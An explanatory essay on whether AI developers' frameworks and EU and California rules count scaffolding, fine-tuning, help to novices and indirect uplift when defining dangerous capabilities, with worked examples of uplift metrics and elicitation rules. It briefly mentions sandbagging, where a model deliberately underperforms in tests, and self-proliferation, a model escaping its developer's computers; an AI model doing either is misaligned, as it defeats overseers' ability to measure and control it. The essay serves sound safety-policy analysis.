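# Do definitions of dangerous AI capabilities count scaffolding, fine-tuning and help to non-experts?

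## What uplift means and the forms it takes

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. AI developers and governments define these capabilities to know when a model needs stronger safeguards. But people rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to search engines and other software, train it further on their own material, combine it with other models, or have it teach them a subject they never studied. Any of these can make a model more dangerous than a simple test would show, and a definition may or may not count them.

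In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's computers and run elsewhere). They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused them or the model itself used them harmfully.

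A capability threshold is the stated level of a dangerous capability at which a company's or government's rules require stronger safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on the amount of training computation, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the probability of a catastrophe, which is closer to what people want to know but very hard to estimate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum (2025), presents capability thresholds as a compromise. By May 2025, they were the most common kind of threshold for biological risk in company frameworks.

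In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first major AI company to publish a "responsible scaling policy". The Alignment Research Center, a research group, had first suggested such policies, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) borrowed graded safety levels from biological laboratories. If a model shows certain abilities, certain protections must be in place before the company trains it further or releases it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which divided each of several categories of risk into levels and kept a scorecard of the current levels.

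### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. A model that repeats a page of a textbook gives little uplift to a user who already has the textbook. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable.

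There are two ways to put a number on it:

Uplift as a difference = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

Uplift as a ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success with the baseline)

P is the probability that someone from the group of interest completes the task. The baseline is whatever tools and knowledge that person has without the model under test. The two formulas can give very different impressions, as in this example with invented numbers.

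| Invented case | With the baseline | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is rare | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 percentage points | 10 |
| Success is common | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points | 1.5 |
| Nobody succeeds without the model | 0% | 1% | 1 percentage point | no finite value |

In the rare case, the model adds only nine successes per thousand attempts, but that is a tenfold increase. Estimating harm requires the difference in success rates, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes. But for something like bioterrorism, nobody knows the number of attempts. The ratio of the success rates is still informative then, since it gives the factor by which the existing risk grows, however many people try.

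Vaccaro and colleagues make the ratio their main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. Where nobody succeeds without the model, they read the infinite ratio as a warning that the model has turned an incapable person into a viable threat. That makes sense for true probabilities, but researchers observe counts, which can be zero by chance. Suppose a trial of the rare case, where the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, puts 50 people in each group. The chance that no one succeeds is 0.999 to the power of 50, about 95%, in the baseline group and 0.99 to the power of 50, about 60%, in the group with the model. The most likely outcome, at about 58%, is therefore no success in either group, so the trial shows no uplift even though the true ratio is 10. The chance that only the group with the model has any successes is about 38%, and in that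 case the observed ratio is infinite. The ratio also depends on how a rating scale is numbered. A plan that improves from 4 to 8 on a scale of 0 to 10 has a ratio of 2. If the scale is relabelled 1 to 11, the same improvement runs from 5 to 9 and the ratio falls to 1.8, although the difference is still 4 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the term "treatment effect" instead of "uplift", because "uplift" implies that access to AI helps people, when it can also make them worse at a task. It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvement between model versions, a different quantity that involves no human user.

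Confusion also arises because some assessments count safeguards and others don't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing level of risk from the risk after a model is released with safeguards. A result near zero could mean that the model is harmless, or that it is dangerous but well safeguarded. Capability thresholds usually concern the model's underlying ability. In 2023, Anthropic explicitly defined its threshold by a model's knowledge and abilities, whether or not safeguards stop it from helping.

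Neither formula specifies how much uplift is too much. Company thresholds for biological risk refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's threshold for requiring "material uplift" without giving a figure.

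### What the baseline contains

Changing the baseline can change the measured uplift as much as changing the model. In another invented example, 2% of people succeed at a task with the online resources of 2023, 8% with everything available today, including other companies' models, and 10% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points (fivefold) over the 2023 resources, but 2 points (1.25-fold) over today's.

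The smaller figure represents marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. It is the right measure of what one release changes. But a whole industry can become dangerous through a series of releases that each add little risk compared with the last, so some companies fix the baseline at a particular year. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice as an open question, since a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting but may prove too rigid as the world changes. Anthropic took a middle course in 2023. It could lower a model's level if dangerous information became more widely available, but not because of other companies' language models, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom".

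Many thresholds do not specify whether the "unaided" human in the comparison already uses AI, a gap the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also notes. The guidelines also warn against using "baseline" for a measurement of the same people before they get the model. People can improve on a second attempt without help, so a separate group without the model is needed to isolate the model's contribution.

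### Four forms of help

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It can teach a model a specialty, and it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. 1% of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, and far more organisations could spend $5,000 than could have trained GPT-4.

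Scaffolds and tools change what surrounds a model without changing the model itself. A scaffold, or harness, is software that lets a model plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Davidson and colleagues measured such gains by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. One 2023 scaffold had a model search through possible solutions and learn from its mistakes. On a programming test, its gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than tenfold. It needed no further training, though each use took about 80 times as much computation. The estimates are rough because the team worked from other people's published results, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds, better prompts and extra computation per task are all post-training enhancements, the improvements people make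 after a model's main training.

Finding these gains in a test requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says testers should look for the score a model could reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The DeepMind researchers admit that there is always some further way to raise the score, and they leave open how much effort is appropriate. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead set a limit based on cost, counting whatever the best known techniques could add for less than 1% of the cost of training. That would have covered most, but not all, of the enhancements in Davidson's survey. The limit also rises with the cost of training, so a $1 billion training run allows an attacker's budget of $10 million.

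A developer might object that a heavily fine-tuned model is no longer the model it released. The distinction behind this objection is real, but I would not put much weight on it here. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviours already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends its reach, which good enough demonstrations can do.

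If a cheap fine-tune on public material is enough, the user ends up with the ability either way. The objection is stronger where the extra training would need rare expertise or secret data.

Assistance to novices changes what the user can do without modifying the system. A novice is someone with no specialist training in the harmful task, though the frameworks often refer to people with a basic technical education. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), working largely at Amazon, set limits on participants' education. For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject, and could be studying for a degree in the field but not have finished it. For nuclear weapons, there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses.

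These limits matter because the choice of group changes both probabilities in the formula. An expert may often succeed without the model and gain little from it, while a complete beginner may fail even with excellent instructions. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between help in creating a plan ("generative" uplift) and help in improving an existing one ("revisionist" uplift), and a model could be good at one but poor at the other.

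Indirect uplift is help that reaches the user through other models, specialised tools or many steps that each look harmless. A general-purpose model might be unable to design a molecule but able to install a specialised design program and explain its results to someone who could not have run it alone. Testing the model and the program separately would miss what they can do together. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user can supply a missing ability or get it from other people or AI systems, and that a model's tools may later include other models that did not exist when its developer tested it.

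The forms combine in practice. A novice may work with a fine-tuned model inside a scaffold and get better at using it over time. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify in advance, and where possible vary, the scaffold, the fine-tuning, the computation per task and the user's familiarity with the model.

### Where a form of help can drop out

Suppose a company tests a model on tasks related to a dangerous capability and treats a score of 40% as an indicator that the model has reached the threshold for that capability. (Anthropic's 2023 policy used such an indicator for autonomous replication, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.) In this invented example, the model scores 12% with plain prompts, 31% with a scaffold and 48% after fine-tuning. The threshold and the starting model are the same in all three tests, but the company would conclude that the model has reached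 the threshold only after fine-tuning it.

If the company reports 31% and concludes that the model is below the threshold, fine-tuning can have dropped out in any of three places.

One is the wording of the threshold. The company may have defined the capability as something the model can do "as offered to customers", who cannot fine-tune it. The 48% then falls outside the definition, and the testers have made no mistake. Such wording is defensible while only the company has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but not if someone steals them or the company publishes them.

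Another is the test rule, the framework's instruction on how to test a model against the threshold. The threshold's wording may be broad enough to cover any use of the model, but if the rule requires tests only with the product's standard tools, testers who follow it will not see the 48%.

Finally, the test actually run may understate what fine-tuning can achieve, even if the wording and the rule both include it. The team might have had only a week, or chosen poor training data, and never got above 36%. Anthropic planned for this in 2023. If it became apparent that testers had failed to bring out the full abilities of a deployed model, and that the model could pass the evaluations, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and assess existing uses for serious risk.

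Depending on the problem, the remedy is a new definition, a new protocol, or more and better testing under the existing protocol. Testing can also go beyond the definition. Testers sometimes fine-tune a model even though the threshold's wording includes nothing about fine-tuning. A score of 48% is then good evidence about the model, but the company can still dispute whether the model has reached the threshold.

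An evaluation can leave out help to novices even when the threshold explicitly mentions them, because the company may test only the model's own answers to questions. A score of 48% on such a test measures what the model can do by itself. A novice using the model might do worse, by misreading correct instructions, or better, by catching errors the model missed.

A company can guard against some of these gaps with a safety buffer, which means acting at a lower level than the one it fears. If the company in the example lowered its indicator from 40% to 30%, the scaffolded test would trigger it, but the test with plain prompts still would not. Fine-tuning added 17 points to the scaffolded score. If it added the same to every model, a scaffold-only test would need an indicator of about 23% to catch a model that fine-tuning could bring to 40%. A company that never fine-tunes in its tests cannot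 know the size of that gain. Davidson and colleagues recommended buffers for this reason, and Anthropic's 2023 policy had one, equivalent to a sixfold increase in training computation. Several enhancements in Davidson's survey were equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase on the benchmarks used to measure them. The comparison is loose, and Anthropic also planned to retest every three months to catch such improvements, but a sixfold buffer alone would not have covered gains of that size.

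## What company frameworks count as a dangerous capability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have mostly used capability thresholds to name the people a model might help, such as novices, and test rules to name the techniques that might make it more capable, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. Readers therefore need both to see what a framework covers. Anthropic's policy, however, contained a detailed test rule until 2026 and now contains none.

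### The texts in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document introduced in 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they should be.

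OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It accompanies the Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, and repeats that document's biological thresholds almost word for word as the upper two tiers of a three-tier scale. For cyber capabilities, Tier 2 copies the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but specifies who is helped, referring to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The High threshold mentions no particular user.

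OpenAI may be about to make a larger change to its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra, a model then close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that threshold, the first the company had put there, and described Astra's abilities in terms that match the 2025 wording.

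Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was the last before a complete rewrite in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if others continue without strong safeguards. A table now lists the thresholds alongside both the plans and the recommendations.

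Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its Frontier AI Framework, identifies catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each. It rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. A model is Critical if it could do so while still in development, or if its release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

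### Who receives the help

For biological and chemical weapons, all three companies ask roughly whether a model could help non-experts. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field as a novice. Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Meta asks whether a model could give small groups of people with low or moderate skill enough scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

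The definitions agree only loosely. A physics graduate who never studied biology fits Anthropic's description, but perhaps not OpenAI's, which requires a relevant background. Only Meta's "low skill" could describe someone with no technical education. Anthropic's wording also covers both creating and using the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold included nuclear and radiological weapons, but by April 2026 the company had narrowed it to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

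Two of the frameworks explicitly count teaching. OpenAI's description of the biological category includes "skill-building", and Meta lists the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts among the capabilities behind its scenario. This matters when a user learns from a model for months and then does the work without it.

Help to experts falls under separate, higher thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, and Meta's framework includes outcomes for well-resourced groups of skilled people. Anthropic substantially rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, explaining only that the new version should better track the threat it is concerned about (Anthropic, 2026).

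In April, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. It now asks whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists. A model reaches the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to design and deploy a weapon, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold is wider in that the weapon only has to match COVID-19 in its consequences, but the standard for help looks stricter. A model that let an existing team of specialists work a third faster might have counted as significant help in April, but it doesn't replace a specialist.

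For cyberattacks, none of the three companies' frameworks mentions novices. OpenAI defines its High threshold by what the model automates, while Meta refers to lower barriers and savings in cost and time. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them, and none of the four thresholds in its current table covers cyberattacks.

A company whose threshold covers help to novices isn't necessarily committed to testing with novices. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model it assesses. In biology, these cover the model's knowledge of the stages of an attack and its ability to use tools, for instance to order materials online. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, wants more evidence, it can request "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. Meta likewise treats uplift studies as a possible next step if a model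 does well enough on earlier evaluations. Starting with cheap tests is reasonable, because a model that cannot answer the questions itself is unlikely to get a beginner through the work. But whether anyone measures help to novices then often depends on the cut-off in the automated test.

### Tools and scaffolds

OpenAI includes tools in its Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model is Critical if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and have it complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a dangerous agent without human intervention. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The High threshold for cyberattacks doesn't include tools, but it covers automating an attack from start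 to finish, which a model that can only write text couldn't do.

When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it explained that the model could find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access". Testing Astra without tools would not have measured the capability that the threshold describes.

OpenAI's testing rule goes further than its thresholds. Its tests are meant to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers should use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They should also allow for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in tests than in real use, by either overcoming it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since people will build better scaffolds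 afterwards.

Assessors must judge how much higher the real figure might be. In its newer document, OpenAI repeats the point about lower bounds and adds "appropriate safety margins", but gives no figure and no longer lists the techniques. It does report that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Meta gives the most practical detail. Its testers supply a scaffold optimised for the task and enough computation for performance to level off, then read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. One passage refers to the scaffolds available in the planned release, but another refers to those in "the current ecosystem". These ranges are much the same for a model that outside developers can connect to their own software, but the first could be much narrower for a model available only inside a Meta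 app.

Meta's cyber tests depend on the kind of release. For internal use, it tests the base model alone. For apps and programming interfaces, it adds scaffolds and tools, and for models that users can fine-tune, it also adds fine-tuning. A cyber test of the base model alone would miss a danger that Meta includes in its definition of Critical, which covers danger that arises while staff are building a scaffold around a model.

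Meta also publishes a numerical cut-off. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for its two main cyber outcomes and needs no harder tests. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which makes the cut-off easier to reach than it sounds. If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds with probability p each time, then

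P(at least one success in ten) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds in 13% of its attempts at a challenge has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If all the challenges were equally hard, it could therefore reach the cut-off while failing 87% of its individual attempts. Once a model reaches the cut-off in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the release until it has tested the model on more realistic attacks. Allowing ten attempts counts one form of help, the extra computation that a patient attacker can buy.

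### Fine-tuning and stolen weights

None of the current thresholds mentions fine-tuning. OpenAI's testing rule is to match its tests to the access it expects users to have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it will release the weights. The rule doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to train a model in a dangerous subject before testing it if the weights will stay private.

This assumes that nobody steals the weights. OpenAI addresses theft by requiring strong security controls for any model that reaches High. But if a model scores below High partly because no one fine-tuned it, OpenAI doesn't have to apply those controls, even though the result depends on the assumption that the weights are safe.

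Anthropic avoided this circularity in 2025. Its testers had to assume that thieves might steal the weights and users might get around the safeguards, so they had to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The minimum requirement was only basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, which doesn't teach it any virology.

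Anthropic also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were "surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training enhancements. If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold. "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use the techniques without confidential information or large amounts of specially built infrastructure. Anthropic also allowed some margin for the possibility that users might modify the model through its own fine-tuning service, or that thieves might do so in the months after testing.

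Meta's approach falls between these two. Its testers may fine-tune any model, and they commit to training it on the relevant dangerous subject if Meta is considering releasing the weights or might let customers fine-tune it through an API. For chemical and biological risks, Meta's Critical level also covers scenarios where someone steals the weights before release.

Meta is also the only one of the three to mention help that involves other models. It "may additionally explore" what a model can do in combination with others when a user divides a task between them. It also lists the use of biological design software among the capabilities behind its scenarios for skilled groups. OpenAI's "tools and equipment" could cover such software, but a second chatbot isn't obviously a tool in that sense. A threshold for one model also doesn't settle who is responsible when models from two companies each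 supply half of the help.

### How Anthropic's test rule became a reporting duty

Over three years, Anthropic replaced specific numbers with principles, and later moved to disclosure. Anthropic explains in its change log that it dropped the 1% limit on elicitation and the sixfold buffer of 2023 because specific methods can go out of date and the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. From October 2024, testers had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. The 2025 rules on theft, scaffolding and fine-tuning belonged to this principles-based stage.

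The 2026 rewrite removed those rules from the policy. Anthropic now writes that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it covers evaluations in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each model covered, a report must include the evaluations, their results and other evidence about what the model can do. Anthropic also promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but it doesn't require these evaluations to use scaffolds or fine-tuning, or to match any particular attacker's resources.

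Anthropic could still test as thoroughly as before, and a good Risk Report would show how, but the company no longer commits to doing so in advance. Under the 2025 text, an outsider who learned that Anthropic had tested a model without the minimum fine-tuning could have said that the company had broken its policy, whereas now they can say only that the evidence is weak. Anthropic wants independent reviewers to assess its reasoning in public, but it is required to commission a full review only if a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, asks for one.

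Anthropic's policy still addresses modified models. For novel weapons, the company recommends protection strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through stolen or modified weights. Anthropic therefore considers fine-tuning when deciding how to protect a dangerous model, but the policy doesn't state a role for it in deciding whether a model is dangerous.

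### When a changed model needs another test

A model can gain a search tool or a fine-tuning service after it has passed its tests. OpenAI lists changes that can lead to a new assessment, including enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features, if the change means that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. A new agent that substantially extends what AI can do also qualifies for assessment, even if OpenAI uses it only internally.

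According to a footnote, however, OpenAI ordinarily takes no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High, unless there is reason to believe that the model's capability has increased significantly. The same applies when it distils such a model (trains another on its outputs) or quantises it (stores its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run).

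Skipping the tests is sensible for quantised models, since quantisation rarely makes a model more capable. For fine-tuned models, much depends on the exception. The subject of the training data can supply a reason to test, as when a model is fine-tuned on virology protocols rather than customer-service conversations. But when the training is general, such as training to improve reasoning or tool use, the most reliable evidence of whether a model needs testing would come from the tests that the footnote allows OpenAI to skip.

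Meta similarly lets a model with a "non-material" modification, which can include fine-tuning, a scaffold or a new tool, inherit the original model's rating even if the modification increases a relevant capability. Meta requires a new report when a change is material, and its examples include adding agent scaffolds, code execution or tools for biological analysis. Several small improvements could each inherit the old rating, although together they might amount to a material change.

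A fixed schedule guards against that kind of drift, and against better techniques developed by outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if the model had not changed. It counted calendar time because it had no measure of the progress. The interval had been three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Risk Reports now come at least every six months and cover every publicly deployed model, but Anthropic does not commit to testing those models again with the latest techniques.

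### Baselines and marginal risk

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so a model's help to a novice counts even if a rival's chatbot could give the same help today. Anthropic's baseline for its novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no date for its threshold on people with basic technical backgrounds. Meta considers only outcomes that people could not currently bring about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. The conventional tools in its baseline can therefore improve from year to year, but the baseline never includes another company's language model.

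Other companies' models matter more to how a company responds to a dangerous capability than to how it defines one. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The definition of High stays the same, so a model that met it before the reduction still does.

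Anthropic likewise allows itself to argue that its models add little to a risk that other companies' models already create. If it relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing risk. Its 2023 policy was stricter about rivals' models.

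One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has changed what that pace is compared with. In April 2026, it defined the doubling relative to the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace observed before AI contributed much.

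Suppose progress would have slowed to half its past pace without AI, but AI tools restore the past pace. This doubling could have satisfied that part of the April definition, but it doesn't satisfy July's because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. As a result, the threshold doesn't count the tools' effect in this example, even though it would usually be considered a large uplift.

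### Whether the wording is broad enough

There is a good argument that these definitions already include every form of help. The thresholds mostly concern what someone could accomplish with a model and place few limits on how. If a biology student succeeds only because the model runs inside a scaffold that finds papers and checks each step, the model has still helped the student. Anthropic applies its thresholds to "AI systems", which is broad enough to cover a model together with the software around it. Listing techniques in each threshold could backfire, because readers might assume that anything unlisted is excluded. A phrase such as OpenAI's "best presently-available scaffolds" covers new scaffolds as they appear, without revision. Google DeepMind's standard of a motivated bad actor is open-ended in the same way.

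Critics of the frameworks can answer that most of the inclusive phrases depend on a word that the company interprets. OpenAI fine-tunes according to "expected" access, and Meta retests after a "material" change. Anthropic's 2025 case for safety did not have to anticipate "surprising" advances. The people who apply these words work for the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reaches a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations on safeguards. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

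Some of this discretion is hard to avoid, since no one has a figure for "meaningful" help that would work for every weapon and every kind of user. A company has much less excuse for not specifying which methods of boosting the model's performance, such as scaffolding or fine-tuning, its testers must try. OpenAI and Meta both commit to testing with scaffolds and to fine-tuning under stated conditions, and they didn't need to predict next year's techniques to do so. Anthropic's current policy leaves too much open, even if its testing is excellent. OpenAI's text is stronger, but it makes fine-tuning depend on the access OpenAI expects, which is a weakness because the model could be stolen.

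In the table below, "threshold" means the company's definition, or its explanation of the definition, includes the form of help. "Test rule" means the form of help appears only in the instructions for testing, and "not mentioned" means it appears in neither. A broadly worded threshold may still cover a form of help marked "not mentioned". Indirect uplift has two rows because the companies treat specialised tools and other models differently.

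| Form of help | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Meta, version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds and tools | Threshold (tools, at Critical); scaffolds in the test rule | Test rule | Not mentioned | Threshold (scaffolds built during development); also in the test rule |
| Fine-tuning | Test rule, depending on expected access | Test rule | Not mentioned, except under safeguards | Test rule, with training in the dangerous subject if users may be able to fine-tune |
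| Help to novices | Threshold (biological and chemical) | Threshold (biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological) | Threshold (biological and chemical) | Threshold (biological and chemical) |
| Indirect uplift through specialised tools | Threshold (tools and equipment, at Critical) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Threshold (biological design software, as an example) |
| Indirect uplift through other models or small steps | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Test rule, optional |

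## What laws and official codes count

A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it has to follow the law. The European Union and California both regulate the developers of the most capable models. EU rules describe in detail how developers should test their models, while California defines the harm and largely leaves testing to them. The EU texts therefore count more of the four forms of help.

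### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

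The definition does not mention any technique or type of user. Harm caused by a novice using a fine-tuned model could qualify if it was reasonably foreseeable.

Under the EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, expects this level to rise over time. A model released in a few years could therefore give a beginner the same dangerous help as one of today's leading models without having high-impact capabilities. As backstops, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations), and it lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. A company can contest the presumption, but not by pointing to its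 safeguards.

Fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the 10^25 operations, as does the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer throws away. But a developer that distils a small model from a large one can leave out the computation that trained the large one, so the small model could inherit dangerous abilities and still stay under the limit. Scaffolds don't add to the total because they involve no training.

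### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations but does not specify which techniques to use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's.

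Signatories to the Code must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code counts both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. It therefore covers help to both novices and experts. For cyberattacks, this coverage is broader than that of the company frameworks.

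The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios, and they must match the context in which people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. The second standard covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers products already built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. So a developer that knows customers run a rival's model in a popular coding agent can't test its own model only in a chat window just because it sells no agent.

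It is less certain that the Code requires fine-tuning. The Code lists it among the techniques testers might use, along with scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and extra computation at the time of use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also treats these techniques as examples. But if a risk scenario includes an attacker who can fine-tune the model, the first standard requires testers to match that attacker. A developer would find it hard to defend leaving out fine-tuning for a model with public weights. For a private model, much depends on whether the developer writes a scenario in which someone steals the weights or misuses a fine-tuning service. This rule is better than OpenAI's, which ties fine-tuning to expected access, but it still lets the developer choose the scenarios.

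Indirect uplift is relevant earlier, when the developer identifies risks. Samwald and colleagues list access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", and interactions with other models as possible sources of risk. The developer need not test every combination of models, but it would have trouble justifying a risk assessment that considered none.

The Code also calls for testers to have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a team that had only a week to fine-tune a model, as in the earlier example, would need to justify the shorter time.

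The Code's definition and its test rule differ most on help to novices. The Code lists "human uplift studies" as a possible method, alongside question sets and benchmarks, but signatories don't have to run one. They must, however, show that their results are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. This requirement should make developers more likely to run studies with people, although they could try to meet it in other ways.

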